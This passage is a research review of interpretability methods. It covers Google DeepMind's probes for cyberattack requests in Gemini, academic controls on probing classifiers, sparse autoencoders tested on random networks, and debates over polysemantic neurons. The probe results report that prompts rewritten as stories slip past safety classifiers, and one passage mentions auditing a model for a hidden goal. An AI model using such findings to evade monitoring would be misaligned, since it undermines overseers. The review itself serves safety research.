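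That condition leads to a further objection. A method that helps people understand a model may lose to a simpler one that only improves a score, and if researchers use scores to decide which work continues, they may never gain that understanding. The team can answer that an explanation has to make successful predictions but doesn't have to beat baselines, and that a proxy task can itself measure understanding, as when researchers try to uncover a goal that colleagues have hidden in a model. This answer works better for individual findings than for methods, which do have to beat baselines. The team thinks most safety-relevant contributions from interpretability are about methods, because facts about today's models may not hold for future ones. Most work would then face the stricter requirement, and whether it continued would depend on whether anyone had designed a task that rewards understanding.

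### Probes for Gemini

In the team's January 2026 paper on Gemini's cyberattack probes, Kramár and colleagues applied the rule to a method. They found that existing designs were weak on long prompts. The weakness is clearest in a standard linear probe, which averages its scores across all tokens. A harmful request of 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 contributes only one part in 9,000 to that average. The probe missed 99% of attacks in long prompts.

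The researchers therefore changed how the probe combines its scores. The design they chose computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, so harmless text elsewhere can't dilute it. They compared it with older probes and with Gemini models prompted to classify the same requests. The overall error in the table counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

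| Classifier | Overall error | Missed attacks in long prompts | Missed attacks rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 6.18% | 99.13% | 47.56% |
| Attention probe, which learns how much weight each token gets | 3.53% | 87.88% | 43.39% |
| Same, also trained on long prompts | 2.38% | 1.34% | 35.50% |
| Selected new probe | 2.64% | 3.03% | 42.46% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 6.06% | 20.65% |

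Training on long prompts worked slightly better than the new probe design but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The new probe came close to Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The team also tried letting the probe decide clear cases and passing uncertain ones to Flash. This had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide and those of most combinations overlapped.

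The comparison supports a claim of strength 5 about a tool, but it does not explain how Gemini represents cyberattacks. Even as a tool, the selected probe was only partly successful, since it missed more than 40% of the attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

The rule also allows work that makes later proxy tasks easier, such as Gemma Scope 2. Google DeepMind recommends using Gemma Scope 2's SAEs to find latents connected to a behaviour and its transcoders to build attribution graphs.

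## Academic probing: controls on what the probe itself learns

In Google DeepMind's test, sparse autoencoders failed to beat a simple method, the linear probe. By then, language-processing researchers had spent years working out when to trust a probe's results. A probe learns from labelled examples, so it can reach the same high accuracy whether the model represents a property or the probe has learned to infer that property from something else in the activations, such as which word the model is processing.

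*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a survey, traces probing to studies from 2015 that predicted grammatical properties from lists of numbers representing words. Early authors took a high score to mean that the information was readable or extractable, or that the representation was good, but they often didn't define these terms.

### Probes on an untrained network

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018), Zhang and Bowman compared LSTMs trained on different tasks, including translation and next-word prediction. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a sentence one word at a time. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech and its "supertag", one of 1,327 labels that largely determine how the words of a sentence fit together. They also probed an untrained LSTM with random weights.

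When the probes could use all the labelled sentences, an untrained network, which has learned no grammar, came within 3 percentage points of the best trained one on parts of speech and within 8 points on supertags.

When the probes were trained on only 1% of the labelled sentences, the untrained network did much worse, falling below every trained network and even below a rule that gives each word its most frequent tag. The best trained network lost only 2 points on part-of-speech tagging and 9 on supertagging.

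Zhang and Bowman suspected that, with plentiful data, the probe was memorising which tags go with which words. A random network transforms its input consistently, so its activations still carry traces of the current word and its neighbours, and a probe trained on enough labelled sentences can recover those words. To test this, they trained probes to name the neighbouring words. Probes on the untrained network did better than those on any of the trained ones.

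This comparison shows what training added to the network, but not how much of the probe's score on a trained network comes from memorisation, because the probe can memorise there too.

### One random label per word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the trained network and changed the labels. Their main task was part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one random tag and used it for every occurrence of that word, so if "run" was assigned "adjective", it counted as an adjective in every sentence. They drew the tags in proportion to their real frequencies, so common tags stayed common.

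Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and remembering its tag. Each word must keep the same tag throughout. If every occurrence had its own random tag, a probe could memorise its training sentences but would still perform at chance on new ones. With fixed tags, what the probe memorises carries over to new sentences, as it may in the real task. The best possible score is the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus whatever guessing adds on the rest.

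Hewitt and Liang then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two LSTM layers on top of a layer that represents each word without its context. On the first LSTM layer, the linear probe had a selectivity of

97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0

They also tried an MLP probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. Its selectivity was

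97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5

The MLP learned arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about ELMo, even though it is very slightly higher than the linear probe's. The linear probe's 71.2% accuracy on arbitrary labels also matters, because researchers often assume a linear probe is too simple to learn a task by itself.

The usual precaution at the time was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training. A moderate amount left the MLP's selectivity at 4.1. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points, so the probe had needed most of its capacity only to memorise.

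A more selective probe can be less accurate on the real task. In a harder task, the probe had to find which other word in the sentence each word depends on. The control rule attached each word to itself, to the first word or to the last word. The MLP scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. A simpler probe had a selectivity of 6.6 but scored 89.0% on the real task. Hewitt and Liang accepted that the simpler probe may be unable to extract some information about sentence structure, and that researchers might reasonably choose an MLP and then tune it for selectivity.

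### How selectivity reorders the layers

Several earlier studies had found that ELMo's first layer gave better part-of-speech accuracy than its second. Hewitt and Liang compared the two layers again, along with an untrained LSTM that ran on ELMo's own word representations. These are the results for the linear probe, with the control accuracy worked out from the other two columns:

| Activations | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
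|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Probe accuracy is higher on ELMo's first layer, and selectivity is higher on its second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify words more easily from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and uses them as a clue to the part of speech. Accuracy alone might suggest that the second layer had learned nothing about parts of speech, because it barely beats the untrained LSTM. But words are much harder to identify from the second layer, and the probe tags them almost as accurately, so it probably relies on something ELMo learned.

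This is a hypothesis, since selectivity doesn't show which clues the probe used on the real task. Comparing layers this way has another problem. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that if the control task measures only the probe's ability to memorise, control accuracy should depend only on the probe. But when the researchers replaced a trained model with a random one, control accuracy dropped substantially for all three probing methods. Control accuracy also depends on more than the probe in the table above, where the same linear probe scores from 65.2% to 75.7%. Selectivity is therefore easier to interpret when researchers compare two probes on the same layer than when they compare two layers.

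### Measuring the probe's effort in bits

Accuracy measures how well a probe performs after training, but not how much it had to learn. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed measuring both together. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible.

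A good probe makes the message shorter. If it gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, so a label with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a label with probability 1/8 takes three. Without a probe, each of 45 equally likely tags takes log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits. But Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so the bits needed to give it to him must also be counted.

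The "online code" handles this by having both of them train the same probe as they go. Alice sends a small block of labels at the full price. She and Bob each train a probe on that block, and she uses it to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ₊₁ | xᵢ₊₁), summed over i = 1 to S − 1

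Here K is the number of possible labels, t₁ is the number of examples in the first block, and S is the number of blocks. The probe pᵢ has trained on the first i blocks, and xᵢ₊₁ and yᵢ₊₁ are the activations and labels in the next block. Voita and Titov started with 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the total at each step.

A shorter code means that the probe predicted well after seeing few examples, which is possible only if the labels follow from the activations in some regular way. A probe that has to memorise words one at a time keeps paying for words it hasn't seen. Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with an MLP that had two hidden layers:

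| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control | Code length in kilobits, real / control |
|---|---|---|
| Word representations | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| First LSTM layer | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| Second LSTM layer | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

On the word representations, the probe predicted the random tags more accurately than the real ones, but the code for the random tags was much longer because learning them took more examples. Across ten probe designs on these representations, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Which of the two LSTM layers had the higher accuracy depended on the probe's random starting point, but the gap between their code lengths stayed large.

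The first LSTM layer ranks above the second by code length but below it by Hewitt and Liang's selectivity measure. The two results are compatible. Subtracting the code length for the real task from that for the control task gives 419 kilobits for the first layer and 602 for the second, so the second layer ranks higher once the control is included. A probe both learns parts of speech and memorises words more easily from the first layer. Whether easier memorisation should count against that layer depends on what the researcher wants to claim about it.

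Voita and Titov also returned to the comparison with an untrained network. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, accuracy was only 2.1 points higher with a trained ELMo layer than with a random one (97.8% against 95.7%), but the code for the random layer was about 50% longer. Zhang and Bowman could expose such a gap only by removing most of the probe's training data.

### Whether a representation can add information

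Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, questioned what probes were supposed to measure. If the aim is to find out how much information a representation R contains about a property T, then the natural quantity is the mutual information

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows R. A model computes its representation r(S) from a sentence S and nothing else. A theorem called the data-processing inequality then gives

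I(T; r(S)) ≤ I(T; S)

Computing a representation from a sentence can lose information about the property but can't create any. Pimentel and colleagues argue that it loses none either, because two different sentences will almost never produce exactly the same representation, so in principle someone could recover the sentence from it. The representation, like an encrypted copy of the sentence, therefore holds exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and researchers know this before they train a probe.

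Pimentel and colleagues gave the opposite advice to Hewitt and Liang: researchers should use the most accurate probe they can build, however complex. A probe's performance gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the representation and the property, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that has learned the task and a representation that encodes the property. Pimentel and colleagues also criticised the control task. Its ideal solution is a lookup table, and they saw no reason to prefer probes that are bad at memorising, since people memorise a great deal when they learn a language.

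They did want a control, and proposed comparing a representation with a version of it that has lost its context:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

The function c keeps only the identity of the word. The paper applied this method to a multilingual version of BERT, another language model from 2018, in eleven languages, using standard word vectors as the version without context. BERT provided more information about parts of speech than the word vectors did in only five languages, and never by more than 9%. It provided more information about the grammatical relations between words in all eleven, but by at most about 12%.

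In Turkish, BERT's measured gain over simple word vectors for parts of speech was −4.2%, although the theory rules out a negative gain. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the probes, which had finite training data and approximated the true quantities badly. BERT contained the information, but the probe had more difficulty extracting it from BERT than from the word vectors. The researchers' measurements therefore depend on how easily a probe can extract the information, and they concluded that future work should define ease of extraction rigorously. Voita and Titov's code length is one candidate, because it accounts for the number of examples a probe needs.

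The choice between selectivity and gain may matter less than the argument over it suggests. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that the two have very similar errors when researchers measure both in cross-entropy, the average number of bits per label. The experiments give this only weak support. In three languages, the rank correlation between selectivity and gain was only 0.09 to 0.16, although switching between accuracy and cross-entropy while keeping the same criterion gave equally weak correlations.

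The information-theoretic argument implies that a claim of strength 1 is uninformative if it means only that some method could recover the information from the activations, because that is nearly always true of anything a reader could tell from the prompt. A claim that a direction represents harmful intent becomes informative when a simple probe can find that direction from a modest number of examples, and ideally when the same probe can't do so in an untrained model.

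### Information that a model has but doesn't need

Even if a probe is simple, selective and quick to learn, the model may not use the property it finds. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by making a property useless for the model's task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. For comparison, they trained other networks on the same amount of ordinary data.

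Probes recovered tense equally well from networks trained in the ordinary way and networks trained only on past-tense sentences. For one type of network, accuracy was 82.9% and 82.8% respectively, where guessing would give 50%. None of the verbs in the probe's test sentences appeared in its training sentences, so it could not have memorised their tenses.

Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which other researchers had trained on large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, accuracy for the same type of network dropped to about 63–64%, again with little difference between the two kinds of training data.

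In the tense experiment, an automatic procedure sorted the sentences, and its labels matched the standard benchmark's only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences were probably included by mistake. An artificial version avoids this problem. Networks had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random. The "c" had no bearing on the answer, yet probes could tell whether a string contained it far more often than chance. Networks with fewer units kept less of this irrelevant information, which suggests that a network may keep it simply because it has spare capacity.

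Ravichander and colleagues concluded that nobody should use a probe's accuracy to determine what a model relies on, and that a failed probe can be more informative than a successful one. Their networks were small and did a single task. A large language model predicts all kinds of text, so almost any property will help it predict some of that text. The question is then whether the model uses the property for the behaviour under study.

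According to Belinkov, the gap arises because the probe plays no part in the model's own predictions. By 2021, studies that intervened on the activations had given mixed results. One found that models use the features a probe identifies. Another used amnesic probing, which removes a property from the activations, and found that a property can be easy to decode but matter little to the model's predictions.

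Belinkov advises choosing the control to fit the claim. Control tasks with random labels suit properties of single words, and datasets in which the property never varies suit properties of whole sentences. A claim that information is easy to extract requires a measure of the probe's complexity, and a claim that the model uses the information requires an intervention. Of the five strengths, controls on the probe can establish strength 1 but not strength 2.

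### Control tasks on current language models

Barez and colleagues still present control tasks and selectivity as a standard check on probes, and researchers have applied them to newer models such as Llama and Qwen.

In one recent case, a control task reversed the conclusion. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, studied directions that make a model perform a simple task, such as giving the opposite of a word. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, adding the direction worked although the logit lens could not find the correct answer at any layer beforehand. Nadaf then trained MLP probes, in case the answer was present in a more complex form, and ran a control task. When the task was to name an object's colour, the right answer was among the probes' top ten guesses more than 82% of the time. But the control task showed that the probes were relying on how common each label was,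 and Nadaf rejected six apparent successes on this task. In five of the original ten cases, no method found the answer, so a failure to decode something doesn't show that an intervention can't produce it.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) used selectivity, a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task, to compare two properties of German words in Qwen2.5-7B. For inflection, the grammatical form of a word, the selectivity of linear probes rose from 0.286 at the input to 0.597 at the last layer. For the lexeme, the dictionary word behind the form, it never exceeded 0.113. Selectivity could be this low even if the model still represents the word's identity. If the control labels depend on the word, a probe that identifies words well will succeed at both tasks, and the subtraction will hide its success.

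The original design works only where word identity is the likely shortcut. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) addressed a different shortcut in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They took activations from a model's written reasoning and patched them, one at a time, into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled each activation by whether the patch produced the right answer, then trained linear probes to predict the label. Activations from the same piece of reasoning resemble one another, so a probe could do well by learning which question an activation came from. The researchers therefore tested each probe only on questions it had not trained on, and they also ran control tasks. The average AUROC over 25 tasks was 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B, and the probes could predict the label in every task for Llama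 and in all but one for Qwen. Because the labels record the result of an intervention, they tie the probe more closely to the model's behaviour than a human annotator's labels would.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that its task needs no control of this kind. Its probes count the characters in a word, and the researchers test them only on words absent from training, so memorising words would not help. The researchers also use a single linear layer to limit what the probe could memorise. This deals with the problem Hewitt and Liang identified, although a probe could still rely on something else that correlates with the count.

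Other studies use a weaker control under a similar name. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained probes on 13 models to distinguish three states of the evidence available for an answer. Accuracy was between 0.69 and 0.91 on the real labels and averaged 0.332 on shuffled ones. No probe can predict shuffled labels for new examples, however much it can memorise, so the score would have been about a third in any case. The check can expose some mistakes, such as test examples that leak into the training data. It doesn't measure what Hewitt and Liang's control measures, because the shuffled labels follow no rule that a probe could learn and reuse. *Refit the Probe* (2026) preserves more structure by swapping whole sequences of labels between inputs, so a probe can still learn which labels are common at each position. The control probes did no better than guessing from those frequencies, while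 nearly all the real probes were close to perfect.

Selectivity scores are also hard to compare between tasks. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tracked them while the Pythia language models trained. For two properties of sentence structure, selectivity rose steadily but stayed negative throughout. For tasks about how often tokens occur together, selectivity was higher than the real probe's score, because it is calculated by subtracting the control probe's score, which was negative. The control probe could not predict labels for unseen words, and its R² was below zero, the score for always guessing the average.

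A probe for a property of a whole prompt, such as harmful intent, can use many shortcuts besides word identity. It may respond to phrasing or to the dataset a prompt came from, and assigning random labels to words would reveal neither. Wang and colleagues' test, which turned questions about bombs into questions about bread, is closer to the kind of control needed here. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem using an imaginary translation model whose training data contains no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors. A neuron that fires for doctors in this data may represent the profession or the gender. To find out which, researchers have to test it on men who aren't doctors.

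## Whether convincing examples can arise by chance or selection

Anthropic's case studies rely on what Olah and Jermyn call the signal of structure, a pattern too complex to be noise and with no plausible source other than the model. Researchers can check for other sources by repeating the procedure where the model can't have supplied the pattern, much as the probing literature does with probes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. Méloux and colleagues point to similar results in AI, where probes, SAEs and even causal analyses have produced plausible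 explanations of networks with random weights.

### One BERT neuron on three collections of text

Researchers at Google encountered this problem when studying what single neurons in BERT respond to. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes neuron 221, for which the most activating sentences followed a different pattern in each collection of text. Among questions from the website Quora, they asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they described events and began with a date. In novels, they showed characters taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Someone who searched only one of these collections would have found a clear, consistent pattern and missed the other two.

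To see how common this was, the team showed annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them how it had chosen each set. Some sets held the top sentences for one of 25 neurons, and others held the top sentences for one of 33 random directions in activation space. Another 29 sets held sentences drawn at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets, 82% of the random-direction sets and 14% of the random sets. A neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text.

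The patterns were mostly real, since random sentences seldom produced them. But they revealed little about the neurons, because random directions produced them just as well. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by the way BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction are often neighbours and have something in common. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space, so a different collection supplies different neighbours. Some patterns probably came from the annotators, who varied widely in how many they found.

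The "neurons" in this illusion were the 768 numbers in BERT's final output for a sentence. There is less reason to expect those numbers to have individual meanings than to expect it of an MLP's hidden units. The annotators also saw only the most extreme examples, whereas Olah and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues looked at weaker activations too. Some directions did keep their meaning across collections. For 1.9% of the pairs of a neuron and a common token, the token became steadily more or less frequent along the neuron's direction in all four collections, which would almost never happen by chance. Even so, top examples from one body of text can't establish what a direction represents, however striking they are.

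### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Bricken and colleagues had found that latents from a one-layer model with shuffled weights could score well on automated tests. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried the same check on full-sized models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal models and on three random versions of each. The first was the model before training. For the second, they replaced all the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. For the third, they did the same but kept the trained weights in the layers that translate between tokens and activations. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token.

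Llama 3.1 70B used example texts to write explanations of 100 latents from each SAE. It then read passages with some tokens marked and used only each latent's explanation to judge whether those were the tokens that activated it. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower.

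One reply is that a random network still carries the structure of its input. Suppose an activation x is a mixture of a few features out of many:

x = Dz + noise

The columns of D are the feature directions, and most entries of z are zero. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W produces

Wx = (WD)z + W · noise

The list z stays the same and only the features' directions change, so an SAE can search for the features again in their new directions. Text has this kind of structure before any model processes it, because most words and topics are rare. On this view, the SAE works correctly and describes something real.

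This reply defends SAEs as a tool but gives up the inference from the structure they find to what the model has learned. If the structure comes from the text, it has an outside source, which Olah and Jermyn require researchers to rule out. Random layers may also add some apparent structure of their own. When Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a small random network, SAEs could rebuild the outputs from fewer active latents than they needed for the inputs. Heap and colleagues leave open whether the text or the random layers matter more.

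Another reply is that automated scores miss differences that people would notice. Heap and colleagues found one such difference by measuring how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained networks, the spread grew in later layers, as expected if latents there represent more abstract things. In random networks, most latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens. This supports the human raters' preference for the trained model's latents in *Towards Monosemanticity*. But the measure describes whole dictionaries better than single latents, because trained models also have many single-token latents, and the spread was consistently high in the noise control, where no latent could have meant anything.

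### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and made parts of the SAE random instead. They began with artificial data. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers that combined about 20 of 3,200 known features. They gave every SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active latents, which nobody knows for a real model. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all from among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and it recovered 99.9% when every feature was equally common. How many features an SAE recovers therefore depends heavily on its design, but this difference did not show up in the reconstruction scores.

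Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B in three versions, each restricting what the SAE could learn. In the frozen-decoder version, the decoder keeps its random starting directions and only the encoder learns. In the frozen-encoder version, only the decoder learns, so the texts that activate each latent are largely left to chance. In the soft-frozen-decoder version, the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

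| Version | Variance explained | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The two columns come from different SAE designs. For the editing score, the researchers changed latents to make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, and checked that it still gave French as the language spoken there. In an automated interpretability test, GPT-4o mini used a description of a latent to tell passages that activate it from random ones. The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. When a classifier could use only one latent to detect a concept such as sentiment, the version with a frozen decoder and the trained SAE both scored 0.70, where guessing gives 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that in a dictionary of 73,728 latents, some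 will match any given concept by chance.

The soft-frozen version comes closest to full training, but it is much less random than its name suggests. A direction can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and still reach 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, where unrelated directions have similarities near zero, 0.6 is a strong match. The encoder was also free to learn. The fully frozen versions are a cleaner test, and they did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. Training the SAE therefore did help, though the near ties suggest it helped less than it should have.

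The experiment also weakens the claim that close reading would expose a bad latent. When the researchers read the examples for the best-scoring latents, they found abstract ideas such as deadlines and words for kindness, even in SAEs with random parts. Gemma was a trained model and may well represent such ideas, but the examples can't show that a latent's direction is one of the model's own units rather than one of many directions that happen to pick up the same texts. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of how people evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

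### What a combination of evidence can rule out

The best defence of Anthropic's practice is that its careful case studies never relied on examples and scores alone. Given Heap and colleagues' result, a random network might well yield a latent that fires on Arabic letters. But in Bricken and colleagues' model, ablating such a latent made the model specifically worse at predicting Arabic text. That could not happen in a random network, which can't predict Arabic text in the first place. The claim about curve detectors has further protection, because the examples, the researchers' own drawings and the weights would all have to mislead in the same direction.

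Combining different kinds of evidence helps only where they can fail independently. A latent's top examples, its written explanation and its automated score usually come from the same body of text, so a quirk of that text can affect all three. Researchers have also combined evidence this way for only a few latents, such as the four that Bricken and colleagues studied in full. Most others have only the kind of scores that latents from random networks can also get.

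Selection raises a separate problem, because a cherry-picked example can prove that something exists, as Olah and Jermyn rightly say, but can't show how common it is. Researchers can easily conclude that something is common when they have only shown that it exists, and they may have made a similar mistake with the field's most famous neuron.

### The neuron for cats and cars

A neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and the fronts of cars became the standard example of polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to several unrelated things. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* used it to introduce the subject to general readers. Researchers usually explained such neurons by superposition, in which a network packs unrelated concepts into too few neurons, and they turned to SAEs partly because of this explanation.

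Everyone agrees that the neuron fires for both cats and cars, but the two could still be related in how the network represents them. *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the standard argument that they are unrelated. If the neuron stood for something like sleekness, images generated to excite it should also include snakes or ferrets. Researchers who tried this with similar neurons got only cats and cars. The test rules out sleekness, but not a connection that nobody thought of.

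Even if the two features a neuron responds to are unrelated, superposition doesn't follow. Chan (2024), in *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition and lists other possible causes of polysemanticity. In the simplest example, a layer has two neurons and two features, so it has room for both features without superposition, but each neuron still responds to both because the feature directions lie at 45 degrees to the neuron axes.

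In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its canonical examples, though the essay presents this as a working hypothesis. One example is the circuit that first suggested superposition, in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over several dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah had thought this stored "car" where later neurons could read it back. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. The circuit was also the only one of its kind they published, and the only one Cammarata ever saw. The original account was supported by the weights between the neurons, which were never in doubt, as well as by pictures, but it lacked a check on whether the network used the pattern as the explanation required.

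Cammarata's alternative is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one function and extends to related ones. A neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The first and last triggers would seem unrelated to someone who saw only the finished neuron, but someone who watched it during training would see how one led to the other.

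To support this, Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements but the same size and training data. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the new version. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also generally easy to interpret. Neurons in the smaller versions responded to broader categories, such as many kinds of car, whereas superposition would predict mixtures of less related things. These results are good evidence that a network of this kind doesn't have to pack unrelated concepts together. They don't show what happened in the original, which had the architecture that Cammarata blames for its hard-to-interpret neurons.

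Cammarata also retrained the original design and followed its least legible neurons, which seemed to start responding to reasonable, related things. This is more relevant to the cat and car neuron, but it depends on someone deciding what counts as related. A person who already knows what a neuron responded to earlier and later can find a link between most things, and annotators examining BERT saw patterns in directions that Bolukbasi and colleagues had chosen at random.

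### Neurons in language models

Cammarata extends the argument to current language models. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. A 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Models and tools have improved since then, but Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure also depends on the threshold for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as one job.

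Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model as SAEs do. They also built a method for tracing circuits directly through the neurons.

Goodfire followed the essay in November with a technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those groups raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by 2.9%. The researchers also traced which components drive each neuron and which ones use its output. They found that most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest, though they accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

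AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and a second model used them to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. The predictions were right 95% of the time, but the comparison was with random text. In a similar comparison by Korznikov and colleagues, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with partly random directions did almost as well as trained SAEs. Two other tests of the descriptions were more demanding. In one, simulating an ablated neuron from its description, where its activation had been high, repaired 73% of the repairable damage. In the other, the agents were able to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

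Tigges and colleagues compared neurons with random directions when analyzing the neurons' roles. After the BERT result, this comparison matters more than the headline percentages. A neuron should be treated as special only if it has clearly fewer and simpler roles than a random direction in the same layer, judged by the same procedure. High scores for neurons alone could mean that the procedure finds simple roles for any direction.

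In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic researchers (one in its Fellows programme), looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds both to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions have nothing obvious in common, but in both cases the neuron adds "John", the evangelist's name and part of the tool's name, John the Ripper. An automated description of the neuron, based on texts that activate it, didn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They read the outputs with the Jacobian lens, which translates them into words, so they could have missed a second concept that has no word. In *Returning to the Neuron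 Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they report that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers but steered models about as well as trained methods.

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) questions how far the new claims reach. The group applied Goodfire's limit of a 2.9% rise in loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A model with sparse activity can therefore still use far more neurons on one token than a person could read. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. The group has not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire studied, where routing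 depends much less on the token.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) also provides earlier evidence against neurons, from the image model AlexNet. It finds them less complete and harder to interpret than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but raises the issue of which prompts to use, noting that interpretability was meant to explain and anticipate behaviour in unexpected situations. A neuron may function differently on untested text than on ordinary text.

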